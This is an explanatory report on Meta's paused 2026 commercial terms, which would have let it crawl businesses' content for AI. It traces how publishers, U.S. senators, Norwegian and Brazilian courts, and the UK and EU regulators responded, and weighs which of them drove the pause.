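A day later, on October 23, a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms would take effect on November 20 instead of October 30. According to Rijo, Meta's British preview page for the terms still gave the old date that evening.

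Meta postponed the terms by three weeks without changing their wording, and it met none of the Alliance's four requests. A publisher that did nothing would still accept the terms on the new date. Cole puts the removal of "train" after this delay, but Meta had made that edit a week earlier. Cole's order makes the delay look like a bigger concession than it was.

By then, the Movement for an Open Web, which campaigns on behalf of publishers and advertisers, had complained to the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and asked both to suspend the terms. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms*, cites a Reuters report that the group thought the terms could give Meta broad rights to use businesses' content for AI services.

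A week later, CMA (2026) wrote in a press release that Meta had announced the delay "following active engagement with the CMA". It did not say what its officials had asked for or threatened.

### The letters from Schiff and Blackburn

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat from Meta's home state of California, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Zuckerberg at the end of October, asking him to withdraw the terms. Nieman Lab's headline of October 27, which Tameez lists, quotes Schiff's letter as calling the terms "a gross abuse of Meta's power".

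Neither senator could order Meta to do anything. But the two parties agree on little about technology companies, and a complaint from both makes hearings or a bill more plausible. The senators had asked Meta to withdraw the terms, and it later paused them instead.

### The pledge to consult and the Norwegian court order

On October 27 the Norwegian newspaper group Amedia announced that it and nine other Norwegian media groups had asked Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a court can decide the case. EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026) names most of the others, including the public broadcaster NRK, its commercial rival TV 2 and the newspaper publishers Schibsted and Polaris.

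The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) coordinated the case. *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the industry feared the terms would let Meta scrape all of its journalism, including articles behind paywalls. MBL's *Norske mediehus går til retten for å stoppe Meta* (2026) describes Norway as the first country in the world to ask a court to stop the terms.

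On October 28, while that request was pending, Stone posted a new statement on X saying that Meta did not plan to change its policies "without a full consultation with industry groups and leaders". He expected that the consultation could run past November 20, in which case Meta would delay the terms again.

This was a bigger concession than the three-week delay. The Alliance had asked Meta to discuss future changes with publishers, and Meta now said publicly that it would. But Meta could consult publishers and still go ahead as planned. Stone did not say that Meta would change any of the wording, or that publishers would be able to refuse it.

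The court granted the injunction the same day. *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026), a report by the news agency NTB on the Norwegian news site ABC Nyheter, quotes the central sentence of the order. The court barred Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that deals with Meta's European customers, from changing the commercial terms until a final ruling on whether the change is lawful. The November 20 date therefore no longer applied in Norway. Unless Meta got the order lifted, it would have to wait for the end of a lawsuit that could go through several appeals.

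The judge's view of the terms is known mainly through the winning side's account. According to the Associated Press, MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, said the court had accepted two of the publishers' arguments: that the new terms are unreasonable, and that Meta dominates the market in question. Dominance matters because competition law puts extra duties on a company that its customers can't easily do without. If a small social network offered the same contract, a newspaper that disliked it would leave.

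Both findings are provisional. A court that grants a temporary injunction normally decides only that the claim is probably right and that waiting would do harm. MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) dates the start of the legal action to the same week, and October 28 was a Wednesday, so the judge had the case for three days at most, which left very little time to define the relevant market. Meta could argue at a full trial that newspapers also reach readers through search engines, newsletters and their own apps.

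The Associated Press counts 180 media companies behind the request, while EconoTimes and Colliander count ten. Both figures probably refer to the same applicants, since a group like Amedia owns dozens of local newspapers, each usually a separate company.

### The Norwegian publishers' three demands

MBL was not satisfied with Meta's pledge, even with the injunction in place. The Associated Press reports that its chief executive, Randi S. Øgrey, made three demands. Meta should commit in the new terms to respecting publishers' reservations against scraping. It should use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary agreement, and pay for it. It should also not marginalise publishers on its platforms for refusing to sign the new terms.

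The first two overlap with the American letter, although the Norwegians were more direct about money. The Alliance had complained that publishers would get no compensation, but its four requests did not include payment.

The third demand has no equivalent in the letter, and it deals with a weakness in any opt-in scheme. Suppose Meta let newspapers refuse the scraping, and a regional newspaper that refused then found its Facebook posts reaching half as many people. Meta decides which posts people see and changes its ranking systems all the time, so the newspaper would find it very hard to prove that its refusal was the reason. Other publishers would notice the drop too, and might sign.

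### The Brazilian injunction

A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction in a suit by media organisations there. Tameez reports that it came between Meta's pledge of October 28 and the notice of November 5 and blocked the terms from taking effect.

The Brazilian order may go further than the Norwegian one. Nieman Lab's headline described a ban on using journalistic content without authorisation. If that is accurate, the court restricted Meta's use of articles as well as the terms it may introduce. The Norwegian order would not stop Meta's crawlers from visiting a newspaper's public pages under the old terms.

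### The British investigation

On October 30, the day the terms were originally due to start, the CMA opened a formal investigation under the Competition Act 1998. According to its case page, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), the CMA is investigating whether Meta holds a dominant position in one or more British markets and, if so, whether its existing commercial terms, or the revisions to them, abuse that position.

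Being dominant is legal, but Meta is suspected of abusing its position by imposing unfair trading conditions on businesses that need its services to reach customers and audiences. In its press release, the CMA expressed concern that Meta could use content from businesses' websites to develop its own products, including AI features, without giving those businesses a choice about whether or how it does so. This concern is close to the Alliance's second request, and a clearer explanation of the terms would do little to address it.

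Competition authorities more often pursue dominant companies for driving out rivals than for treating their customers badly, but one close precedent involves Meta itself. In 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, Germany's Federal Cartel Office ruled that it had abused its dominance by making users accept terms that let it collect data about them from other websites and combine it with their accounts. The company fought the decision, and the office closed the case only in 2024, after Meta had given users more control.

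Five years would be far too slow for publishers who fear that Meta will build their articles into its products in the meantime. The CMA can act faster by imposing interim measures, which are temporary orders, to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest while it investigates. By October 30 it had little need of them, because it already regarded the terms as on hold.

The CMA expected its first stage, which it describes as rapid information gathering, to last until January 2027. After that it can drop the case or send Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out how it thinks the company broke the law. Meta could then respond before any final decision. The regulator stressed that it had not yet decided whether Meta had broken the law. Meta replied that it welcomed the chance to explain its approach (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’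 content for AI*).

Britain also has a newer law for large technology companies that lets the CMA set rules of conduct in advance. Under this law, the CMA has only limited powers over companies it has not designated as having "strategic market status", and it has not designated Meta. The CMA's board is due to consider the next candidates for designation in spring 2027.

The case page covers Meta's existing terms as well as the drafts, so withdrawing the drafts would not automatically end the investigation. This could matter to advertisers because Southern found crawling and training rights in the current ad terms. The CMA doesn't list the contracts, but its phrase "commercial terms for businesses" could cover the ad terms.

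Separately, the CMA asked Meta for information about its Meta One subscription, after the Federation of Small Businesses raised concerns about the limits on posting links. The regulator had not decided whether to take formal action on that.

### The European Commission's part

The European Commission took less public action. It confirmed that it had discussed the terms with Meta and welcomed the postponement, according to the Associated Press. It did not announce an investigation.

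A spokeswoman, Sara Simonini, mentioned two sets of rules that Meta has to follow. EU law prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position, much as British law does. It also requires "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the Commission, to offer fair terms to the businesses that use their social networks. The second rule would make a case easier to bring, because the Commission would only have to show that the terms were unfair, without first proving dominance.

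Simonini added that the Commission had asked some AI model providers, under the EU's AI Act, for details of their training material. She did not name the providers, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them.

### The notice of November 5

On November 5 Meta took down the preview of the new Commercial Terms and posted a notice in its Business Help Center. In the notice, which Tameez quotes, Meta wrote that the updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026". It said it was still consulting "stakeholders", would say more when it could, and was leaving its existing terms in force. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the company wanted to "take our time to get this right".

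Several outlets had already reported an indefinite delay or a pause. On November 2, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, described the delay as indefinite, and Cole credits the *Los Angeles Times*, whose article is dated November 3, with the first report of the pause. The outlets were probably relying on Stone's pledge, which the CMA had also treated as a pause. But Stone had said only that Meta would delay the terms if the consultation ran late, a condition that the notice removed.

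The pause covered four sets of terms: the Commercial Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms, the Product Catalog Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. Meta had named only the first two when it postponed the terms in October. In *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms*, Rijo (2026) thinks all four were probably part of the package from the start, which fits Meta's earlier announcement that it was merging them.

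Rijo also points out that Meta committed itself to little. In the notice, it did not mention crawling, publishers or AI training, name the people it was consulting, or set a deadline. It could bring back the same text later without contradicting the notice.

The table compares what publishers had asked for with the nearest thing Meta had offered by then.

| Demand | Who made it | Nearest thing Meta had offered by November 5 |
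|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the terms | American publishers and both senators | A pause with no end date |
| Discuss future changes with publishers | American publishers | A public pledge to consult |
| Specify the products and uses | American publishers | The undefined phrase "advertising and business products", from October 16 |
| Make scraping optional for businesses that use Meta | American publishers; Norwegian publishers for AI products | Nothing |
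| Name the crawlers | American publishers | A list on its website of its most common crawlers, outside the contract |
| Respect robots.txt or other objections to scraping | American and Norwegian publishers | Public statements about robots.txt, outside the contract |
| Pay for journalism used in AI products | Norwegian publishers | Deals with selected publishers, most of them made before the dispute |
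| Do not marginalise publishers that refuse | Norwegian publishers | Nothing |

Publishers had done well on the first two rows, which concern timing and procedure. On the other rows, their position was roughly the same as on October 17. The pause was still a very good result for a newspaper with no ad contract, because it meant Meta had no permission from that newspaper to crawl its site.

### How much the reporting achieved, and how much the regulators and courts did

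The October 16 edit is the easiest step to explain because Meta made it a day after Nieman Lab's report, before the trade groups' letters, the court cases and the British investigation. Reporters and the reaction to their work deserve nearly all the credit for it.

The reporting also supplied much of the material for the complaints that followed. In its letter, News/Media Alliance cites Nieman Lab for Meta's refusal to discuss paywalls, the deletion of "train" and James Grimmelmann's criticism of the new wording. Someone else might eventually have drawn attention to the clause, since Stephen Beale of The Steampunk Explorer had published it a day before Nieman Lab did. But Meta had given businesses only four weeks' notice, and Nieman Lab's readers run newsrooms and trade associations. Without its report, the complaints would quite possibly have arrived after October 30, when Meta could already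 have been claiming that publishers had agreed to the terms.

The three-week delay is harder to attribute. The CMA links it to its own talks with Meta, though a regulator has some interest in looking effective. The Alliance's letter had also gone out the day before. The two explanations are compatible, because British publishers had taken their complaints to the CMA. But regulators had powers over Meta that publishers lacked, and of the regulators and publishers, only the CMA has publicly connected its own work to the new date.

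Stone posted the pledge to consult at 4:47 p.m. Oslo time on October 28, based on the posting time that X encodes in the post's ID number. ABC Nyheter published NTB's report of the Norwegian court's order at 6:04 p.m. that day. Meta's lawyers may have heard from the court before the press did, so the order can't be ruled out as a cause of the pledge. The request for an injunction is a more likely cause because it had been public since the day before, as had Schiff's letter.

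By November 5 Meta faced injunctions in two countries and an investigation in a third. None of these prevented it from introducing the terms in the United States, where the Associated Press had found no lawsuits and no regulator had announced a case. Meta could have launched the terms in some countries and not others, but it paused them for everyone. It already treats Europeans differently in some ways. An article by Cole in late October explained how people in Britain and the EU can, for the time being, object to some uses of their data for Meta's AI.

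Legal pressure is still the more convincing explanation for the pause. When bad publicity peaked in mid-October, Meta narrowed a sentence in the terms. It gave up its start date only after regulators and courts became involved, and going ahead in America would have given the CMA an example of the terms it was investigating in operation. American publishers therefore benefited from cases brought largely by others. The Movement for an Open Web called the British investigation and Meta's retreat a "significant win", but warned that technology companies would keep trying this sort of thing unless regulators quickly made clear it was unacceptable.

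Meta attributed its change of course to feedback from publishers. That was surely part of the reason, but it is also the explanation a company would prefer to give while a regulator is examining whether it abused its power over publishers.

### The consultation planned into 2027

On November 18, Meta gave more detail about the consultation. According to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, the company will hold talks with news organisations and others in three stages. It expects to show them and regulators a revised draft in early 2027, but gave no new start date.

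The plan answers one of Rijo's criticisms, because publishers now know roughly when to expect a text. They should also see it before it becomes a contract they can accept by posting a link. In October, Meta had written the terms, set the date and begun notifying businesses before most publishers knew there was anything to discuss.

The CMA may receive the draft at about the time it finishes its first round of information gathering in January. Since the investigation covers revisions to the terms, the CMA could examine the new wording in the same case. Meta therefore has a reason to make the scraping optional, or at least much narrower, before sharing the draft.

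The Norwegian order could be harder for Meta to deal with. On November 8 Rijo noted that nobody had reported the end of either injunction, and the Oslo order forbids Meta to change its commercial terms until the courts have finally decided whether the change is lawful. Meta could argue that the order covers only the October text and that a rewritten contract is a different change. The publishers could answer that it is the same change if the new draft still makes them accept scraping to keep a Facebook page.
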